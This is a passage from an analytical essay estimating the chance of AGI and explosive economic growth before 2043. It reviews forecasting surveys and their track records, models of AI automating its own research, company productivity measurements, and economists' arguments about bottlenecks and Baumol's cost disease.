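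These dates used to be much later. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on Metaculus had shrunk from 50 years to five, counting from 2025, even for the test with robotics. That put the expected date at 2030, so the later forecast of 2032 for the stricter test had, if anything, moved back slightly. Most of the shift toward earlier dates happened before the fast progress of 2026.

Surveys, prediction platforms and models of computing power all show a move toward earlier dates. The RAND review calls these methods independent and treats their agreement as a stronger signal, but it overstates their independence. Metaculus users and survey respondents see the same new AI models, and many have read forecasts based on computing power. If a striking product release leads all of them to expect earlier dates, their agreement adds little to the evidence from the release. The review states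 its own limits, including that language models wrote most of its text, which the researchers then checked.

### Rough chances before 2043

The simplest way to turn a median year into a chance before 2043 is again to assume a constant yearly chance of arrival. The 2023 survey can be used to test this assumption because it reports both the median year and the year in which the chance reaches 10%. For all tasks, the median was 24 years away, so the chance after four years should be 1 − 0.5^(4/24), or 11%. The survey result was 10% by 2027. For all occupations, the median was 93 years away, so the chance after 14 years should be 1 − 0.5^(14/93), or 10%, which matches the survey result of 10% by 2037.

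The assumption fits both cases well, so the table uses it for the surveys and for Metaculus. The panel's figures use its quartiles instead.

| Source | Event | Rough chance before 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 answers | Machines can do every task | 42% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 answers | Machines can do every occupation | 13% |
| Reanalysis of the 2023 answers | Either of these, typical expert | Under 20% |
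| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | Machines can do every task | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | Machines can do every occupation | 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 31% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stricter AGI test | 84% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker AGI test | Over 99% |

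The Metaculus figures are the least certain. Their median is only six years away, so the probability of success before 2043 depends heavily on how likely forecasters think a long delay is. Someone who expects either success by 2032 or a stall lasting decades could have the same median but a probability well below 84%.

The AI Impacts figures are too high for a different reason. AI Impacts explained in 2022 that respondents assume no major disruption sets science back. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the combined chance of avoiding fatal delays from war, pandemics and depressions at 60%. Applying that to the latest survey would lower its 50% probability to 30%. This discount is heavy because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AGI would arrive close to the deadline if it arrived in time at all, but some discount is needed to compare the survey with an unconditional forecast.

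Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they describe different events. An AI could pass the weaker Metaculus test in 2028, and people could still be doing most jobs in 2043. None of the events matches the contest's definition exactly, and the forecasts for the closest matches, on tasks and on occupations, differ by 34 percentage points within a single survey.

### How earlier forecasts have done

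Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI against results, but the dates of many shorter-term forecasts by the same groups have passed. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the Institute's panel, compared some of these forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had done somewhat better.

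| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, above most of the panel: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
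| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecast shows that the experts went wrong by, in effect, extending METR's old trend from before progress sped up. They expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months per doubling. Within three weeks, METR had added a model that achieved almost all of the expected gain.

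Their longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, whereas superforecasters said 2028. The experts allowed three to four years after 2026 for the horizon to grow from 3.4 hours to eight, which takes 1.2 doublings. To forecast this, they would have had to expect progress to become several times slower almost immediately. Some may have had a reason to expect that, but people often give rounder and later dates for questions about the more distant future, and forecasts of AGI look further ahead than any of these.

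The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Todd says the proof still needs formal validation, which could take years, but that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most sceptical quarter of the Institute's panel had given only a 30% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

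Public predictions by prominent people have a worse record and tend to err in the opposite direction, by expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks such predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted one as correct, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

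These five forecasts were chosen for their prominence, so they are a poor sample. They are compatible with Todd's judgement that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, with developments they expected in six months usually taking six to 18. A near-term forecast that is a year late counts as a miss, but an error of that size hardly matters to a question about 2043, while an error of decades, which Hinton may yet prove to have made about radiologists, matters a great deal.

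Todd's comparison is itself biased, because most of the measures are benchmarks and company revenue, where AI has done especially well. Forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Their record therefore supports earlier dates more clearly for milestones defined by capability than for those that require AI to be doing most of the economy's work.

The correction could be large. If everything happens twice as fast as the panel's experts expected in May 2026, the 16.6 years to January 2043 would bring as much progress as they expected in 33 years, by the end of 2059. Their conditional probability for that date is about 65%, so the chance of agreed AGI before 2043 would rise from 25% to 52%. Experts' forecasts for some benchmarks have been off by more than a factor of two, but benchmarks may not measure the remaining obstacles to AGI. Sarma and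 colleagues identify the lack of resolved AGI forecasts as a basic weakness of the field, and without such forecasts nobody can tell how much of this correction to apply.

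## When AI research done by AI would make growth explode

Even if we knew when AI could do AI research, we wouldn't know what would happen next. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists who model research are less sure, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and it is unclear whether better AI would make up for that.

### One equation and three outcomes

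Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given chip. If research effort stays constant, a simple equation for progress is

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the rate of improvement, and β measures diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). When β is above 0, the growth rate falls as the software gets better. When β is 0, the growth rate stays constant, so S grows exponentially. When β is below 0, each improvement makes the next one easier, and S becomes infinite in finite time. The table starts each case at S = 1.

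| Time | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 | – | 22,000 | 36 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of β for industries from agriculture to semiconductors and reports that they are above 0. Steady progress has therefore needed more and more researchers, and a constant research effort would not produce a singularity.

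AI changes this because the effort no longer has to stay constant. Suppose AI does a share f of research work, and a 1% increase in the amount of AI work raises total research effort by f%. Better software gets more AI work out of the same chips, so effort grows as S^f and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × S^f = S^(1 − (β − f))

Automating a share f of the research in effect subtracts f from β, so a singularity now requires f to be greater than β. If β is 0.5, automating just over half of the research is enough. If β is 1, even complete automation gives only exponential growth.

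### The condition for a whole economy

Software is only one of the things that better AI could improve. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect several kinds of research with the production of goods and services. In their model, growth becomes explosive when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α) β_A) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
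|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of work in producing goods and services that AI does | Varies |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of research on software, hardware and general technology that AI does | Varies |
| β_S | Diminishing returns in software research | 1 |
| β_H | Diminishing returns in hardware research | 0.2 |
| β_A | Diminishing returns in general research | 3.1 |
| α | Share of output that comes from ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines | About one-third |

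The formula tracks how a 1% increase in the total amount of AI work affects the economy. That increase raises effort in software research by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S% better. Hardware improves by f_H/β_H% in the same way. General research raises productivity by f_A/β_A%. People invest part of the extra output in more capital, which raises output somewhat further, so the last term is divided by 1 − α. AI working directly in production adds another f_Y%. Higher output pays for more chips, and better chips running better software do more AI work.

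If the original 1% produces another 0.5%, the next round adds 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. The feedback then doubles the growth from other sources, such as hiring more human researchers. If the original 1% produces more than another 1%, each round is larger than the last. The next table applies the formula to several cases.

| Automation | Production | Software | Hardware | General research | Total |
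|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13% of everything | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| All production, nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All general research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, and hardware contributes two-thirds of the total in that case. The β_H value of 0.2 is based on the history of Moore's law, when chip efficiency grew about five times as fast as the number of people working on chips. This may overstate the returns to chip research, because it assumes that the chip industry gained nothing from inventions made elsewhere. If β_H were 1, the same as for software, the threshold would be about 29% automation of everything.

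The third case is less sensitive to that value. With β_H at 1, the total falls from 1.3 to about 1.1, which is still above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues simulate this case using recent trends in AI progress and get a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI does not speed up could limit growth, but Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

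### Why the condition does not give a date

A total above 1 means that growth speeds up, but the time until the singularity also depends on how fast S is growing at the start. In the single equation with β − f equal to −0.3, the singularity arrives after 1/(0.3 × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If S starts out growing by 3% a year, like the world economy, that takes 111 years. If it starts out tripling every year, as AI software has by some estimates, it takes three years.

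The six years in the simulation therefore depend on how fast AI is already improving, and they begin only when AI does all software research and 5% of everything else. The condition can't be used to predict when AI will reach that level of automation. AI would have to reach it by about the end of 2036 for the simulated singularity to come before 2043.

The shares can also change over time. A company might automate half of its software research in a year and then make little further progress, or growth might be too slow for anyone to notice until automation had gone much further. The economic part of the loop is particularly slow if it depends on the output of a whole country. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can also run through a single company, which sells more as its AI improves and spends the money on chips. The revenue of AI companies has been roughly tripling each year,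 so this version is already operating, though investors still finance much of the spending because of what they expect in the future.

### Machines that make machines

Economic growth could also accelerate without automated research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what economic models imply if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. Output is then no longer limited by the number of workers. If machines produce output worth 40% of their own value each year and their owners reinvest half of it, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year even if nobody invents anything. Any invention that makes the machines more productive raises that rate.

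This is the fourth case in the table, where the total is exactly 1 without technical progress and above 1 with even a little of it. Land and other natural resources could prevent a true singularity, but they need not keep growth low. If resources account for 5% of output and the rest depends on machines, growth settles at 1/0.05, or 20, times the rate of technical progress. Technical progress of 1.5% a year would then produce growth of 30% a year.

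Automating general research but not production has a much weaker effect. Trammell and Korinek use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. With that estimate and 1% annual population growth, automating research raises long-run productivity growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. This fits the last row of the table, where the total is only half of what an explosion requires.

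The transition could still be dramatic. If a virtual researcher needs 10^15 operations a second, the chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. But the estimate depends on how much computation one researcher needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 10^20 operations a second or more for a brain, and at that rate the same chips would support about 100 researchers at most.

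Historical estimates may understate what automated research could do. As research has expanded, it has drawn in people less suited to it, but a company can run as many copies of the best AI as its chips allow. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that, without this decline in average ability, research effort would need to grow only about 1.7 times as fast as productivity. That raises the figure in the last row from 0.48 to 0.9, still just short of the threshold. A large AI might also consider combinations of ideas too big for one human mind.

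Trammell and Korinek also describe models in which adding researchers can't raise growth beyond some limit. Some experiments have to follow one another, so a million researchers may finish no sooner than a thousand. Profits can also set a limit, because a company earns money from an invention only until a competitor overtakes it. If inventions arrived ever faster, no company would stay ahead long enough to recover its costs. This second argument seems weaker for an AI company that improves its own research tools, because it benefits from each improvement immediately and doesn't need to sell it.

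On this evidence, automating production is more likely to cause explosive growth than automating software research. But software research will likely be automated first, because it needs no robots and AI companies have strong reasons to automate it.

### How fast software research gets harder

Everything about the software route depends on β_S. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing two growth rates:

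β_S = growth in research effort / growth in software efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and efficiency both grow threefold a year, which gives β_S = 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold, and gets 0.93. It also collects estimates from Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson. The table gives these as returns, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Returns equal 1/β_S, so higher returns make an explosion more likely.

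| Estimate | Based on | Returns | Range | Implied β_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
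| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 | 0.25–1 |

Most of the central estimates are just on the explosive side of 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. If AI also does 5% of other work, the condition is easier to meet. The other terms then add up to about 0.32, so the software term needs to exceed only 0.68, which it does for any β_S below about 1.5. Every central estimate in the table meets this condition.

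The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody knows how fast software efficiency is growing. One estimate, which covers the whole process of developing a model, is tenfold a year. With research effort tripling, that would put β_S at about 0.5. At the other extreme, Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold in eleven years. Dividing Tadepalli's growth in research effort by that rate gives a β_S of nearly 10, which would rule out an explosion through software alone.

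The lowest estimate matters because a software explosion is supposed to work without larger training runs. If better algorithms pay off mainly at larger scale, a company that automates its research with a fixed supply of chips could discover many improvements that it can't use. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same data, which is that researchers expected more computing power every year and so looked for methods that would benefit from it. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other improvements and found them. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because computing power never stopped growing.

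### Research that needs experiments

The calculations so far treat research only as mental work, but AI researchers also need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if the number of chips stayed the same.

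A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on each input indicates how much that input contributes to research. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, so their work would count for about a third of research effort. If AI replaces all the researchers but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, f_S in the explosion condition is effectively one-third instead of 1. With β_S at 1 and 5% automation elsewhere, the total falls from 1.3 to about 0.66, well below the threshold.

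This calculation is probably too pessimistic. More efficient software lets researchers run the same experiment with less computing power, and good researchers can learn more from each experiment or try ideas on small models first. But experiments may also have to grow as the leading models do, which would offset some of these gains. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute the first for the second. Their estimates ranged from no substitution at all to easy substitution, a range that includes nearly every position in the dispute.

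An experiment inside a company could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, with AI providing the labour to keep costs down. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone publishes such results, the limit on experiments is the best reason to doubt that automating software research would be enough by itself.

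### Better researchers and more of them

Another weakness of the standard equation is that it treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

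He finds that a software explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same computing power across them.

For efficiency, the returns have to exceed 1, and Tadepalli estimates them at 1.07, as the table shows. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizons. He estimates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's suite that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The equivalent return for capability is 3.45, which is also above 1.

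The capability figure relies on METR's tasks having the same mix of lengths as real research, but METR chose them as a test and did not sample them from researchers' work. With the least favourable mix he considers, the return falls to about 1.4. If research tasks also can't substitute for each other at all, the return falls to about 0.5, and the capability condition fails.

Tadepalli then drew his uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, and only efficiency did in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The draws are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

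The model leaves out important factors. Omitting the computing power needed for experiments makes an explosion look easier. The model also omits full automation of research and AI with better judgement than any person about which research directions to pursue, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

### A test that companies could apply

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that an AI company could run with each new model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that growth would explode if each extra point sped up research by at least about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

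The 15% comes from following the loop once. Across past models, tripling the computing power or the efficiency of algorithms has added about seven points to the index. If each point raises research effort by slightly more than 15%, seven points roughly triple it. With β_S at 1, tripling research effort eventually triples the efficiency of algorithms again, so the loop sustains itself.

They estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Passing the test would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold over the same period. At 9% a point, seven points raise research effort by only about 85%, so each round of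 the loop is weaker than the last.

But an average over 16 points can't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19%, which is enough to make the loop self-sustaining. A twofold gain over the same eight points would be only 9% per point, which is too little. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing. Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining therefore seems right for the period as a whole, but much less certain for the latest models.

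A company could also pass the test without much effect on the rest of the economy, if AI improved mainly at work that a program can check. Some gains would run out quickly even within AI research. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, further work can at most double its efficiency. AI progress could therefore speed up only briefly.

### What the companies measure, and who checks it

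Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures published by Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

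None of these figures measures research speed. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, particularly if AI writes longer programs. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is striking partly because it started from such a low share, which must have been at most 1% six months earlier because a share can't exceed 100%. The increase does show that the company found this use of its scarce chips worthwhile.

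Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. This measures roughly the quantity that f_S represents in the explosion condition. But Anthropic published only the overall shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result or see which tasks remain to be automated.

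The main outside check comes from METR, and its figures are lower. In its 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to two times as productive. These are also people's own estimates, though not from employees describing their company's product. An earlier METR study timed experienced programmers and found that AI slowed them down in early 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a lead author who works at METR, so METR is involved in the theory as well as the measurement.

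Tests of AI working alone give mixed results. Recent models generally beat people who have eight to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but the models often fail at complicated debugging. Reviewers have rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers, but AI has shown weaknesses in judgement and execution when trying to carry out whole projects.

Outsiders can't tell how close a company is to the threshold because the most important numbers are still missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets companies spend on running AI. They ask companies to publish that share, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and the proportion of technical advances that AI makes.

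People inside AI companies expect AI research to be fully automated soon. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Outside forecasters have been more cautious about the effects. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. They made those forecasts before the rapid progress of 2026.

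If Clark's date of the end of 2028 proves right and AI also does 5% of other work by then, the six-year simulation puts the singularity at the end of 2034. Even if full automation came eight years later, the simulated date would still fall just before 2043. A delay in automation is therefore a smaller threat to a singularity before 2043 than a loop that is too weak. If experiments limit research as severely as the rough calculation suggests, or β_S is well above 1.5, AI could take over all software research in 2028 without setting off explosive growth.

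## Why slow tasks could hold back growth

An AI company could automate all of its own research while people elsewhere in the economy still nurse patients, rewire houses and approve building plans. Many economists expect such tasks to be bottlenecks that limit total output however fast everything else improves. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input or task can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, more of one task is useless without more of the others, just as extra steering wheels are useless without extra cars. Above 1, enough of one task can make up for having none of another.

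### What free and unlimited work would add

Suppose machines start doing a share s of the economy's work, measured by what that work costs now, for nothing and in unlimited amounts. If the supply of everything else stays the same and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the economy behaves like a ten-hour job. If a machine does two of the ten hours instantly, the job takes eight hours, so people finish 10/8 as many jobs in the same time. Making 20% of tasks free and unlimited therefore raises output by only 25%.

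| Share of work made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 512 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 | 2 million |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | 500 billion |
| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks. As the elasticity approaches 1, even partial automation has enormous effects, so a forecaster needs evidence about the elasticity before using the formula.

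In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3 as their main value. Software is about 2% of US output, so making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. For AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what employers pay for labour, or a third of GDP, the formula gives a gain of about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% from a later article by Charles Jones, but for replacing half of all inputs. That matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2.

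The 19% figure applies only if the displaced workers do nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for physical work would double and output would rise by about 48%. If investors then doubled the stock of buildings and machines too, output would be 2.4 times its starting level. Office workers can't become electricians quickly, so 19% may be a fair guess for the first year or two, but it is a poor guide to the economy after a decade of adjustment.

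### Why fast-improving sectors shrink

The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Their products get cheaper, people don't buy enough more to offset the lower price, and spending moves to services that have barely improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

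For example, an industry whose productivity grows by 10% a year adds four percentage points to economic growth when it makes up 40% of the economy. Once its share falls to 10%, the same productivity growth adds only one point.

Computers have followed this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income paid for information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, as an elasticity below 1 predicts. They also cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Those estimates include firms' ability to hand whole tasks over to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still.

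This is good evidence about σ, but it doesn't show which tasks will remain scarce. Faster computers still left people to decide what to calculate and to act on the answers. If AI takes over those tasks too, σ could stay at 0.3 while the share of work left to people falls to almost nothing.

The economist William Nordhaus turned the same reasoning into a set of tests in his 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* If information technology were becoming able to replace everything else, its share of the economy should rise, capital should take a growing share of income, and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

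Jones and Tonetti's data partly update these tests. The falling income share of information technology still counts against a singularity. Capital's share of income, however, rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as a singularity would require. At that pace it would take about 150 more years to reach 100%. But the data end before most of the recent spending on AI. A process that feeds on itself would also look slow until shortly before it became fast, so tests of this kind are better at confirming an acceleration than at predicting one.

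### How much growth came from automation

To estimate how fast bottlenecks might disappear, Jones and Tonetti first work out what automation has contributed since 1950. In their model, a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine at the moment when both cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. This gives

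TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead

where the lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. For American private business the numbers are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all the growth comes from the second term.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become very good at tasks that were already cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero. On this account, past growth has depended on firms steadily automating new tasks, which partly explains how growth could stay near 2% a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

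The weakest part of the calculation is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's tasks and judge when firms had automated each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, machines' lead over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1, and the conclusion about automation's importance no longer follows. The paper is also still changing. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces an earlier abstract that put the lead at no less than five points, but the March version gives at least three across the industries studied.

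### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti use these results to simulate the future in a model where automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites the corresponding figure from the earlier version, a gain of 4% by 2040, as typical of the results that puzzle people in the AI industry.

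In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Charles Jones gave newer figures for this case, which he called "Moore's Law everywhere", in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The last column of the table extends each simulation to 2043, assuming that growth keeps accelerating towards infinity along the same curve.

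| Version | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 | Rough growth in 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 6.1% | 9.6% | 12% |
| May 2026 | 7.3% | 13.0% | 17% |

The same extrapolation has growth reaching 30% a year in about 2052 in the March version and 2047 in the May version. Income in the March version would become infinite in 2057, which is consistent with the simulation's own result of shortly before 2060. So even the scenario that Jones and Tonetti regard as extreme does not reach explosive growth by 2043, though growth of 12% a year would still double output about every six years.

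Neither simulation describes the present very well. The fast one starts with growth of more than 4% in 2020, which the United States did not sustain, so a real acceleration of this kind would have to begin later or be steeper. The slow one assumes that AI does not affect how fast machines improve.

The two simulations also differ less fundamentally than their dates suggest, since the difference over the next few decades is one of speed. In the model, growth eventually explodes if firms automate more than roughly 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical estimate is 1.7%, almost exactly at that threshold, though how to count tasks is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti also tried making 3% of tasks impossible to automate, which rules out an explosion and eventually lowers growth to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slow simulation, this makes no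 visible difference for 75 years.

Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that machines that can do everything people do may well raise growth, but that most of the gain has to wait until firms have automated the vast majority of the bottlenecks. He also allows for a more pessimistic possibility, that inventions such as electricity and the internet kept growth from falling below 2% and AI might only do the same for a while longer. He still expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He warns that bottlenecks may cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits, since breaking one essential part of a system is enough to stop all of it.

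### Acemoglu's four factors

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much smaller number without a simulation. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in economy-wide productivity equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
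| Part of it worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53% | 0.66% |

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the annual figure to around 0.05, because early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. GDP would rise by somewhat more, since firms would also invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range for GDP growth from AI as 1.1–1.6% over the decade.

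Each factor describes the AI of the early 2020s. The 20% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could speed up. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which Acemoglu applied to every kind of task. The 27% is an average from early trials in which workers used AI as an assistant. When he published the calculation, AI models had time horizons of well under an hour. His estimate is therefore a reasonable one of what those tools would do if firms adopted them widely and nothing better came along, but it is not a forecast of what AGI would do.

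*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but excludes the channels that matter most. One such channel is the improvement of machines after they take over a task. Jones and Tonetti found that this improvement produced nearly all the gains from automation. Acemoglu counts a single cost saving for each task, but an AI system that got better every year would keep increasing that saving.

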